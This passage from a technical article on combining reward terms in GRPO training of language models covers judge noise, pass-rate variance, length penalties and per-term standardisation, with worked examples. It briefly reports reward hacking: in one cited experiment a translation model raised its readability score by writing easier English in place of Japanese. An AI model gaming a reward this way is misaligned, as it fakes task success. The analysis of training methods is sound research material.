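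| 5 (wrong, short) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 (wrong, short) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 7 (correct, long) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 8 (wrong, long) | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Both sets have a variance of 0.005. Their covariance is 0.0025, so half of the judge's variance is signal and half is noise. The second set would have given the judge an effective weight of 5% instead of 8%, because its ratings happen to correlate less with the other two terms. Response 7, which is correct but long, scores higher than response 3 with the first ratings and lower with the second. A single group of eight gives a very rough estimate, and the covariance can come out negative by chance. Only the average over many groups is reliable enough to act on.

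Repeated ratings miss some sources of error. At a temperature of zero, a judge normally gives the same rating every time, so the measured noise is zero even if the rating is arbitrary. Changing the wording of the judge prompt can reveal how arbitrary it is. Zhang and colleagues ask for each verdict under a conservative, a neutral and a permissive rule, and count how often the verdict stays the same.

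The method also treats any consistent error as signal. If a judge always gives long responses an extra point, both sets of ratings include it. Signal here means only that the ratings are repeatable, so testing whether they are right requires comparing them with known outcomes.

### One weight in signal, another in noise

Once the variance is split, each term has one effective weight for its share of the signal and another for its share of the noise. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of an exam with 100 one-point multiple-choice items and four free-response items worth up to ten points each. The examiner chooses the coefficients so that multiple choice makes up 60% of the combined score's range and free response 40%.

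Brennan calculates how much of the true-score variance and how much of the error variance each part of the exam accounts for. True-score variance comes from lasting differences between students, while error variance comes from the particular items that happen to be on the exam.

| Part of the exam | Share of score range | Share of true-score variance | Share of error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 60% | 58% | 32% |
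| Free response | 40% | 42% | 68% |

The free-response items have about the weight the examiner intended in separating strong students from weak ones, but they contribute more than twice as much error as the multiple-choice items. A student who is unlucky with one of the four free-response items loses a large part of the mark, while bad luck tends to average out over 100 small items. In this exam the error is only 6.5% of the total variance, so the imbalance does little harm. It would matter much more in a shorter or less reliable exam.

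The imbalance is usually greater in a language model's reward. A verifier that checks an answer against a known solution returns the same result each time, and so does a token count. In the worked example, the judge therefore contributes about 8% of the signal variance but all of the noise variance.

With a coefficient of 1, that noise is 0.0025 out of a total variance of 0.5925, or 0.4%. It can only reorder responses whose totals are already close, such as responses 3 and 7. A coefficient of 5 multiplies the noise variance by 25, to 0.0625, which is 5.9% of the new total variance. Dividing the ratings by their small standard deviation amplifies the noise in the same way. If a judge's ratings are mostly random, reducing the noise before raising the coefficient is better.

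### Average repeated ratings

Averaging $K$ independent ratings of the same response divides the noise variance by $K$ and leaves the signal variance unchanged. In the worked example, the signal makes up 50% of the variance of a single rating, 67% of the variance of an average of two, and 80% of the variance of an average of four. Averages can also fall between the steps of the scale, so averaging the two sets in the table reduces the number of tied pairs from 8 to 3.

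The compute needed for judging grows in proportion to $K$, and each further rating helps less. Averaging removes noise without adding signal, so it also reduces the judge's spread, here from 0.071 to 0.056 with four ratings. This usually lowers the judge's effective weight slightly, and the designer may need to raise the coefficient to compensate.

Averaging repeated ratings can't separate responses that the judge rates 10 every time, or correct mistakes that the judge makes consistently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran four judges 64 times on each candidate solution to research-level mathematics problems. The best judge reached 71 on a measure of how well its scores separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

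Han and colleagues provide some evidence from training about averaging, but for their uplift measurement rather than judge ratings. They ran the second model one, three or five times per condition to estimate how much a piece of reasoning helped. The average score on the programming benchmarks was 53.8% with one run, 54.9% with three and 53.2% with five. They suggest that five runs averaged away useful contrasts between responses. I would read less into this because differences of one or two points could easily be chance, but the results give no reason to use many repeats.

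### Use the whole distribution

If the judge outputs only a number, there is a cheaper way to obtain the average of very many ratings. The code reads the probability of each possible rating and calculates

$$S = \sum_{n} n \cdot p(n)$$

For the two responses that both scored 8 earlier, this gives 8.2 and 7.8. The calculation takes one call to the judge and has no sampling noise.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared this probability-weighted rating with the most likely rating, using GPT-4o and three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across two benchmarks of human preferences and several ways of asking for a judgment, the weighted rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges rated each response alone on a nine-point scale, without written reasoning, weighting raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0%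 to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Much of this gain comes from pairs that the ordinary ratings left tied, which made up 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the weighted rating chose the response that humans preferred 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. The judges' probabilities therefore contained information about responses that received the same rating.

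This information largely disappears if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because by the end of the explanation nearly all the probability is on one rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. With reasoning, the weighted rating therefore differs little from the most likely one. The remaining uncertainty comes from which explanation the judge happens to write, so measuring it requires several explanations. Wang and colleagues also found that, with weighted ratings, judges were more accurate without written reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons where they scored responses.

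*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also supports weighted ratings. In tests of judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters on tasks such as summarisation and translation, weighted ratings agreed better with human ratings than the most likely number did in most usable runs.

The method needs access to the judge's probabilities and depends on how well they reflect quality. Girrbach and colleagues found that it failed completely with Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, which did not follow the instruction to output only a number. It also worked poorly with Qwen3 14B. In both cases, a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations gave better results, but training it requires labelled examples and access to the judge's weights.

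They also tried asking the judge whether a response was good and using the probability of "yes" as the rating. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so this method can replace bunching near the top with bunching at both ends. The probabilities ranked pairs of responses well but correlated less with graded ratings.

### Finer scales and other ranges

When Girrbach and colleagues replaced the five-point scale with a ten-point one, ties became less common for all 12 judges. The results for four of these judges show what happened to the pairs that were no longer tied.

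| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tied | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–5 | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–10 | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Prometheus 7B | 1–5 | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.1% |
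| Prometheus 7B | 1–10 | 34.6% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

For Llama 70B, the finer scale raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 11 percentage points and the share of wrongly ordered pairs by 4. For InternLM and Prometheus, it raised both shares by about the same amount, so although their tie rates fell by half, the new distinctions were no better than chance. In GRPO, such distinctions are worse than ties because they produce advantages that push the model in random directions. A falling tie rate is therefore a good sign only if the signal variance also rises.

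Very fine scales don't reliably remove ties either. Wang and colleagues found that moving from a nine-point scale to a 99-point one lowered Llama's tie rate from 35% to 24% but raised GPT-4o's from 17% to 20%, presumably because GPT-4o used only a few of the available numbers. The best range also varies. *JudgeMoE* tested scales ending at 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100, and each was the best for at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset.

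Even the endpoints of the rating range affect a judge's scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the same responses on 13 numerical ranges, changing nothing else in the prompt, and converted all scores to a 0–100 scale. 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given with a range of 0 to 5. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average score was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10, and 88.3 with 0.3 to 0.7. Scores moved more on tasks that require judging quality than on tasks with a checkable answer.

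A change in the average would cancel in GRPO if every response in a group moved by the same amount, but the experiment compares single responses, so it doesn't show how much of the movement would cancel. Some of the movement is probably ordinary noise. For a range of 0.74 to 1.48, the researchers report that 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points in their main comparison, but 13.8% did in a later one. The safest practice is to use a simple range such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 10 and measure the spread again after any change. A coefficient chosen for one range may not suit another, even after rescaling.

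### True/false verdicts or ratings as rewards

These tests measure how well judges agree with known preferences or ratings. Zhang and colleagues tested how a finer scale affects the model that learns from the judge. Their judge checks a response against a list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted average of the results. The judge either answers true or false for each criterion or rates it from 0 to 10. They trained two models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of eight responses and a judge of either 3 billion or 20 billion parameters. A larger judge then scored the trained models on four medical and scientific test sets.

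Training on ratings gave the higher average in 10 of the 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence that ratings are better, because chance alone would produce 10 or more such results about 23% of the time, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The results by judge are more informative, since ratings gave the higher average in seven of eight comparisons with the 20-billion-parameter judge but in only three of eight with the 3-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge may have been unable to distinguish reliably between points on a ten-point scale, like the weaker judges in the table above.

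Compared with true/false verdicts, ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight training settings and the share of completely uniform groups in seven. They did not make the judgments more accurate. In all four settings with the 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings agreed less often than verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models, yet training on ratings usually produced the better model. This is consistent with the finding by Razin and colleagues that a model can learn faster from a less accurate reward if that reward varies more, although ratings were also more stable than verdicts when the researchers repeated the call.

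Switching to ratings will help less where the true/false rewards already vary. Ten equally weighted true/false criteria allow 11 possible totals, while a single true/false question allows only two. A judge that marks nearly every criterion as met may also rate nearly every criterion highly. In that case, a stricter or more specific criterion would create more useful spread than a finer scale.

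## Measure the spread of pass/fail outcomes and penalties

The pass rate determines the spread of a verifier's pass/fail outcomes, so unlike judge ratings, these outcomes don't need repeated measurement. The spread of a length penalty depends on response lengths and the formula that converts them into deductions.

### From pass rate to spread

Let $p$ be the share of responses that pass, which is also the mean outcome. A pass lies $1-p$ above this mean and a failure lies $p$ below it, so the variance is

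$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the responses pass and falls towards zero at either end.

| Pass rate | Standard deviation | Groups of 8 in which all fail | Groups of 16 in which all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 92% | 85% |

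Pass rates of 5% and 95% give the same standard deviation, but at 95%, every response passes in most of the uniform groups. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0, as in *DAPO*, doubles all these standard deviations.

### The average hides what happens in a group

The standard deviations in the table describe a large sample of responses, not a single group. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0 if no response passes, 0.33 if one passes and 0.43 if two pass. It is never 0.22, the large-sample value for a pass rate of 5%. At that pass rate, about two-thirds of groups have no passing response, so the verifier has no influence in them, but it has considerable influence in the rest.

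If every prompt has the same pass rate $p$, the share of groups in which all $G$ responses fail is $(1-p)^G$, and the share in which all pass is $p^G$. If pass rates differ, using the average pass rate in the first formula underestimates the share of all-fail groups. For example, if the model solves 10% of prompts half the time and never solves the rest, its average pass rate is 5%, but about 90% of groups of eight contain only failures. If a model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, the standard deviation is 0.5 over all responses but zero within every group.

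Uniform groups can also become more common as a model improves, because more prompts reach a pass rate near 100%. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of groups with only zero advantages rose from about 40% to 69% while a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on correctness alone. If a judge score and a length penalty had been added to the reward, most of those groups would have produced an update, but the pass/fail outcomes would not have contributed to it.

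### When every response fails

Suppose all eight responses in the worked example fail the verifier, while the judge ratings and penalties stay the same. The variance of the total falls from 0.5925 to 0.355. The length penalty contributes 0.33125 of the 0.355, so its effective weight rises from 56% to 93%, and the judge's weight is the remaining 7%. The advantages match those calculated earlier without the verifier.

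A smaller coefficient for the penalty is less of a safeguard than it appears.

| Coefficient of the penalty | Its effective weight if two responses pass | Its effective weight if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 42% |

With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty looks negligible in the original group but accounts for almost half of the variance in the all-fail group. If two thirds of the groups were all-fail groups like this one, the penalty's average effective weight would be about 29%. If the judge also gave every response in an all-fail group the same rating, the penalty would account for all of that group's variance at any coefficient above zero.

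With the coefficient at 0.1, the totals have a standard deviation of 0.50 in the original group and only 0.11 in the all-fail group. But GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so both groups update the model with about equal strength.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case of this amplification with fractional rewards. Its models recommend lists of items, and each list earns the share of people who named an item on it. If only one list in a group scores above zero, it receives the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named an item on it or all 40 did. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, training diverged after about 850 steps. A 2-billion-parameter model trained normally with an added control on length. Pass/fail rewards avoid this problem in groups of eight because their non-zero spreads differ by a factor of at most 1.51.

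There is a good argument for dividing by each prompt's standard deviation when correctness is the only reward. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model with one right answer per question. They prove that curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, has an upper limit proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of the pass/fail outcome. Training can therefore take larger steps on prompts where the outcome varies little. In their experiments, the division helped at 1.5 billion parameters and made no clear difference at 7 billion. The proof does not apply to a combined reward when every answer in a group fails, because the standard deviation then measures differences in length or judge ratings.

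### Length penalties without a correct answer

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) penalises the length of wrong answers so that the model does not waste tokens on problems it cannot solve. In a group without a correct answer, however, this penalty trains the model to stop sooner, including on problems it might have solved with a longer attempt.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested length penalties on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with groups of 16 and 1,200 training steps. In the run that is easiest to interpret, the penalty for every response, right or wrong, was 0.3 times its length divided by the maximum length. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.0% and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. Training without a length term kept accuracy at 88.8% and reduced the average to 4,091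 tokens. Most of the penalised model's accuracy loss came after step 400, when it still scored 86.8% with an average of 3,279 tokens.

The penalty in that run could not exceed 0.3, while correctness was worth a full point. The penalty's spread was therefore at most 0.15, which would be small compared with a verifier spread of 0.3 to 0.5. In an all-fail group, however, the verifier's spread is zero, so any spread in the penalty exceeds it.

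Lee and colleagues report a collapse in all eight configurations that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers, and in one of the six that did not. In that one, only correct answers were penalized and accuracy fell to 59.6%, while another run that differed only in its random starting point reached 84.4%. Collapse can therefore happen without a length term on wrong answers, and with so few runs the difference in frequency is uncertain. The paper's general formula also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what the text describes, which makes the runs with smaller penalties hard to interpret.

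The paper attributes part of the collapse to advantages that grow without limit as the lengths in an all-wrong group converge, but its own calculation for two responses gives advantages of exactly 1 and −1, however close the lengths are. The more plausible problem is that the advantages don't shrink, so a difference of ten tokens between two wrong answers produces the same advantages as a difference of 5,000. The paper also describes a weaker but steady pressure towards short wrong answers in mixed groups, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

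### Dynamic sampling

One remedy is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* uses to replace groups whose responses all pass or all fail. When *DAPO* added this filter as the last of several changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%.

The filter has to count verifier passes and ignore the total reward. Dropping groups with equal totals works when correctness is the only reward, but length penalties and judge ratings nearly always make the totals differ. In the all-fail version of the worked example, the totals have a standard deviation of 0.60, so a filter on the total would keep the group. The code should store the verifier's outcomes separately and apply the filter before adding the other terms.

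Filtering requires extra generation. At a pass rate of 5%, the model must answer about three prompts for each group of eight the filter keeps, or about 1.8 prompts for each group of 16. *DAPO* reports little change in overall training time, because a few very long responses account for most of the generation time and the filtered runs needed fewer steps. Larger groups also help without a filter. At the same 5% pass rate, 19% of groups of 32 fail entirely, compared with 66% of groups of eight. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) finds that GRPO improves with group size and attributes this mainly to fewer groups lacking a usable signal.

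The filter can also retain groups that vary only because the verifier made a mistake. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if all eight responses in a group are correct and the verifier's errors are independent, 15% of such groups appear mixed at a 2% error rate and 34% at a 5% error rate. If the verifier wrongly fails one of the eight, that response receives an advantage of −2.47 and the others receive 0.35 each, using the sample standard deviation (which divides by $G-1$). A designer who filters on the verifier should therefore inspect some of the lone failures in groups that otherwise pass.

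Discarding every uniform group also removes some useful comparisons. *RLVP* (2026) gives an example in which four attempts to fix a software bug all fail a hidden test. Some earn a bonus for running the available tests or making measurable progress, while others lose points for running destructive commands or editing the test files.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) partly tests whether the extra signal helps. Its method rewards a 1.7-billion-parameter model for agreeing with the majority answer in its group and adds a score based on the model's token probabilities. When all responses agree, only this added score varies. The average result on four benchmarks was 25.5% without the score, 27.6% with it and 26.0% with a randomised control. The difference between the last two results has a 95% confidence interval of −0.06 to 2.54 percentage points, so the score itself may have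 contributed little.

When every response in a group passes, a length penalty can teach brevity without favoring a short wrong response over a correct one. But half the group may receive negative advantages just for being longer than the rest. With a verifier, a penalty and no judge, a correct response has a negative advantage if its penalty is worse than the group's average by more than $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that passes. This margin is 0.75 points when 2 of 8 responses pass, 0.06 when 15 of 16 pass and zero when all pass. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) discusses the all-pass case and filters out groups in which every response earns the maximum reward.

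A designer can treat all-pass and all-fail groups differently, for example by removing the length penalty only from all-fail groups. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related method, GRPO-λ, which applies a length penalty only to the groups with the highest share of correct responses. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) penalizes length only in correct responses, which has a similar effect because every response in an all-fail group then gets the same length reward.

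### Four shapes of length penalty

A length term can take several forms. In the formulas below, $\ell$ is the length of a response in tokens and $L_0$ is the length at which the penalty starts.

- **Yes/no limit.** A response loses 1 point if $\ell > L_0$ and nothing otherwise. The length reward of Liu and colleagues works this way.
- **Charge per excess token.** The penalty is $-k\,\max(0, \ell - L_0)$, where $k$ is the price of one token. It has no lower limit.
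- **Ramp with a floor.** The penalty is $-\min(1, \max(0, \ell - L_0)/W)$, where $W$ is the width of the ramp. It lies between −1 and 0. The penalty in *DAPO* has this shape.
- **Length relative to the group.** *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, first calculates $\lambda = 0.5 - (\ell - \ell_{\min})/(\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min})$, where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct response earns $\lambda$, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A wrong response earns $\lambda$ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. If all lengths are equal, every response earns 0.

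A standard deviation cannot exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest possible values. For the yes/no limit, the ramp and the relative reward, it is therefore at most 0.5. The penalty in *Read Before You Use* is a ramp that stops at −0.5, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25. A penalty per excess token has no such maximum unless the code cuts off generation at some length.

The lengths in the next table are consistent with the penalties in the worked example, which subtract half a point per 1,000 tokens above 4,000. The ramp has the same slope and reaches its floor at 6,000 tokens. Responses 1 and 7 are correct.

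| Response | Tokens | Yes/no limit | Charge per excess token | Ramp with a floor | Relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5,000 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7,000 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6,000 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 6,000 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 |
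| Spread | | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Spread if response 4 has 20,000 tokens | | 0.50 | 2.56 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the result if response 4 gets stuck in a loop and runs to 20,000 tokens. The penalty per excess token then deducts 8 points, which raises the penalty's spread to 2.56. With all three terms in the sum, the penalty's effective weight rises from 56% to 93%, and response 4 has an advantage of −2.59, close to the lowest value possible in a group of eight.

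The one runaway response also removes most of the differences among the other seven responses' advantages, because it makes the group's standard deviation much larger. Response 1, which is correct and short, drops from an advantage of 1.75 to 0.79. Response 2, which is wrong and too long, rises from −0.32 to 0.21, so training makes it more likely.

The ramp avoids this, since response 4 already had the maximum penalty at 7,000 tokens. In the original group, the floor would also have lowered the penalty's effective weight from 56% to 47%. But once the penalty reaches the floor, shortening a response reduces the penalty only if the response drops below 6,000 tokens. A yes/no limit has the same weakness everywhere except at the limit, where a single token changes the penalty by a full point.

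The floor of the length penalty also has to suit the scores for correct and wrong responses. *DAPO* scores failures at −1, so a correct response with the full length penalty totals 0 and still scores higher than a short wrong one. If failures were scored at 0, the two would tie.

When response 4 grows, the spread of the relative reward stays almost constant, but individual rewards change. Response 7 moves from −0.3 to 0.28, and responses 2 and 8 are no longer penalized, because all three are now short compared with the longest response. The relative reward also exaggerates small differences in length. Two correct responses of 3,000 and 3,010 tokens would receive 0.5 and −0.5 if they were the shortest and longest in their group. The algorithm in *Kimi k1.5* subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so it does not enlarge the length term further when every answer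 is wrong.

*ERR+* (2026) proposes a bounded curve for very long responses. It measures how many standard deviations a response's length lies from the group mean, then applies tanh to keep the score between −1 and 1. This limits the score of a very long response but does little for the others, because that response's length still inflates the mean and standard deviation. A limit fixed in advance avoids this problem. For the eight lengths above, with the curve's sensitivity set to 1, the gap between the scores of the 4,000-token and 6,000-token responses shrinks from 1.01 to 0.35 when response 4 grows to 20,000 tokens.

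### How the spread changes as a model learns

A format check is a pass/fail term, so its spread follows the same formula as a verifier's. The spread is largest when about half the responses have the right format and almost zero when nearly all of them do. The spread at the start of training depends on the model. Before training on tool use, Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the correct format in 4.74% of test responses, and their 3-billion-parameter model did so in 58.37%. The standard deviations are 0.21 and 0.49, respectively.

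For the smaller model, the format check's influence would therefore rise and then fall. If every prompt had a pass rate of 4.74%, all four responses would fail the check in 82% of that experiment's groups. After training with GRPO, 76.33% of the model's test responses had the correct format, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43. At 99%, the standard deviation would be 0.10. These standard deviations pool responses to different prompts, so the average spread within groups is lower.

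The same change can happen quickly with length limits. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell at first. The length term had most of its influence early, when shortening responses was an easier way to gain points than solving harder problems.

Removing a penalty may be unsafe even after the model has learned to avoid it. If 1% of responses still break the rule, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one violation, and the penalty has a spread of at least 0.24 in those groups. The penalty therefore has a strong effect in a small share of groups, and standardising each term separately would enlarge that effect. In the mathematics run with GRPO, the average length reward stayed almost perfect after step 400, but the longest response in each batch began to grow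 sharply. The share of groups with at least one violation and the maximum length in each batch show such changes earlier than the average penalty does.

On difficult tasks, the penalty tends to have more influence than the verifier at the start of training, because few responses pass, so verifier outcomes vary little, while lengths and formats still vary widely. *Kimi k1.5* reports that a length penalty could slow the first phase of training, so its developers began without one and added it later at a constant weight. If the pass rate rises from 5% to 50% in that time, the standard deviation of verifier outcomes grows from 0.22 to 0.5, and the share of groups of eight responses that all fail drops from 66% to under 1%.

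## Rescale each term separately before adding

A judge whose ratings have a spread of 0.07 has little influence beside a penalty with a spread of 0.56. Dividing each term by its own spread before adding removes this difference. Published versions differ in what they divide and which responses they use to calculate the divisor.

### Three formulas

In the formulas below, $X_{i,g}$ is the score of response $g$ on term $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are that term's mean and standard deviation within the group, and $K$ is the number of terms.

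MO-GRPO (multi-objective GRPO), which Ichihara and colleagues proposed in 2025, standardises each term within the group and adds the results:

$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{X_{i,g} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

It does not divide the sum again. If the $K$ terms are uncorrelated, the advantages have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}$, so each added term makes the updates somewhat larger.

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, begins with the same standardisation. It then multiplies each standardised term by its coefficient, adds the results, and standardises the sums over the whole batch, meaning all responses to all prompts in one training step:

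$$S_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\frac{X_{i,g} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad A_g = \frac{S_g - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each standardised term has a mean of zero in every group, so the batch mean is also zero and the second step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This keeps the size of the updates steady when a designer adds a term. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs without this step failed to converge.

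CorrGRPO, a method from September 2026, keeps the ordinary weighted total $R$ and changes only the divisor:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{m} \rho_{lm}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between terms $l$ and $m$ within the group, and the sum includes each term's correlation of 1 with itself. Terms that do not vary in the group count as zero. The divisor is 1.73 for three uncorrelated terms and 3 for three terms that always agree.

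The point at which the coefficients must be applied depends on the method. In CorrGRPO they multiply the raw scores, as in GRPO. In MO-GRPO and GDPO, multiplying a term's raw scores by a coefficient has no effect, because it increases their distances from the mean and their spread by the same factor. Ichihara and colleagues prove that MO-GRPO's advantages stay the same if a designer multiplies a term by any positive number or adds a constant to it. This is convenient when a judge's rating scale is arbitrary, but if code already includes the coefficients in the scores, they will stop having any effect without raising an error. A designer who wants unequal weights must apply them after standardising.

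### What a common divisor can change

GRPO and CorrGRPO divide all the terms by the same number, so each term's share of a group's variance doesn't change. *CorrGRPO* shows that the method's gradient for a single prompt is GRPO's gradient multiplied by a positive number, apart from the term that keeps the model near its earlier version.

The next table gives the advantages of four responses from the worked example, assuming that GDPO's batch has the same standard deviation as this group.

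| Response | GRPO | GRPO without division | CorrGRPO | MO-GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct, short) | 1.75 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 4.04 | 1.71 |
| 3 (wrong, short) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 4 (wrong, very long) | −1.75 | −1.35 | −0.57 | −3.78 | −1.60 |
| 7 (correct, long) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.25 | 0.95 |

The advantage of response 7 is 1.4 times that of response 3 with GRPO, GRPO without division and CorrGRPO, and 7.1 times with MO-GRPO and GDPO.

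A common divisor determines how strongly each prompt contributes to the update. GRPO scales every group to a standard deviation of 1, however little its totals differ. CorrGRPO does not, because its divisor includes correlations but not spreads. In the worked example with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, CorrGRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 0.21 if two responses pass and 0.06 if all fail, so the all-fail group contributes less than a third as strongly. Giving less weight to prompts with small differences is reasonable, but dividing by a common divisor does not change the judge's share of each group's variance.

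Unlike GRPO, CorrGRPO can also produce very large advantages when two terms are negatively correlated. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points, a short one earns 1, and the correct answers in a group are exactly the long ones. The two terms then have a correlation of −1, and the four correlations add up to zero. In the published code, the small constant leaves a divisor of 0.001. If half the responses are correct, they get advantages of 500 and the others get −500, compared with 1 and −1 in GRPO. Most training code limits the length of the whole gradient, but this group would still outweigh the rest of its batch. A minimum for the divisor would prevent this.

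### The worked example after standardising

Standardising gives each of the three terms a variance of 1, but their sum has a variance of 5.58 because the judge's ratings correlate at 0.82 with the verifier outcomes and 0.47 with the penalty.

| Term | Effective weight in GRPO | Effective weight after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 36% | 33% |
| Judge | 8% | 41% |
| Length penalty | 56% | 26% |

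The change helps response 7, which is correct but long. Its advantage rises from 0.45 to 0.95, while the advantage of the wrong but short responses falls from 0.32 to 0.13.

Most of this improvement comes from the judge, which gave response 7 its highest rating. Before standardisation, one step on the judge's ten-point scale was worth a tenth as much as passing the verifier. After standardisation, a step is worth 1.41 and a pass 2.31, so a step is worth 61% of a pass. Few designers would choose that ratio deliberately, but it does no harm here because the judge's ratings happen to agree with the verifier's results.

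The ratio also differs from prompt to prompt. If a share $\hat p$ of the group passes, the standardised gap between a pass and a failure is $1/\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. This gap is 2 when half the group passes and 4.13 when one response in 16 does. Standardising therefore gives correctness more weight on prompts that are very hard or very easy for the model. Any other pass/fail term also gains weight as its pass rate approaches 0 or 1.

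### MO-GRPO's experiments

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and receives a random reward for its choice. There were 50 options, whose true values came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the three reward terms was the chosen option's true value plus noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 in the first term, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The second term also subtracted a tenth of the first, which made the two conflict.

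In tests with a group size of eight, repeated from five random starting points, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO. GRPO learned the second and third terms slowly or not at all, and removing its division by the standard deviation did not fix this.

This test favours standardisation by design. All three terms measure the same true value, so the term with the largest spread is the noisiest, and dividing by the spread reduces its noise. In a combined reward for a language model, however, the LLM judge term often has the smallest spread and the most noise.

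The translation experiments are closer to practice. The researchers trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into readable Japanese. They used two rewards: BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, a score for how easy Japanese text is to read. On test data, the standard deviation of jReadability was 2 to 3.5 times that of BLEURT. If it were three times as large and the two rewards were uncorrelated, jReadability would supply 90% of the variance of their sum.

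GRPO raised readability in all three models and lowered translation accuracy. With Llama, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. One output restated the English sentence in easier English and received a readability score of 0.99.

GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model.

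| Model | GRPO | GRPO without division | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

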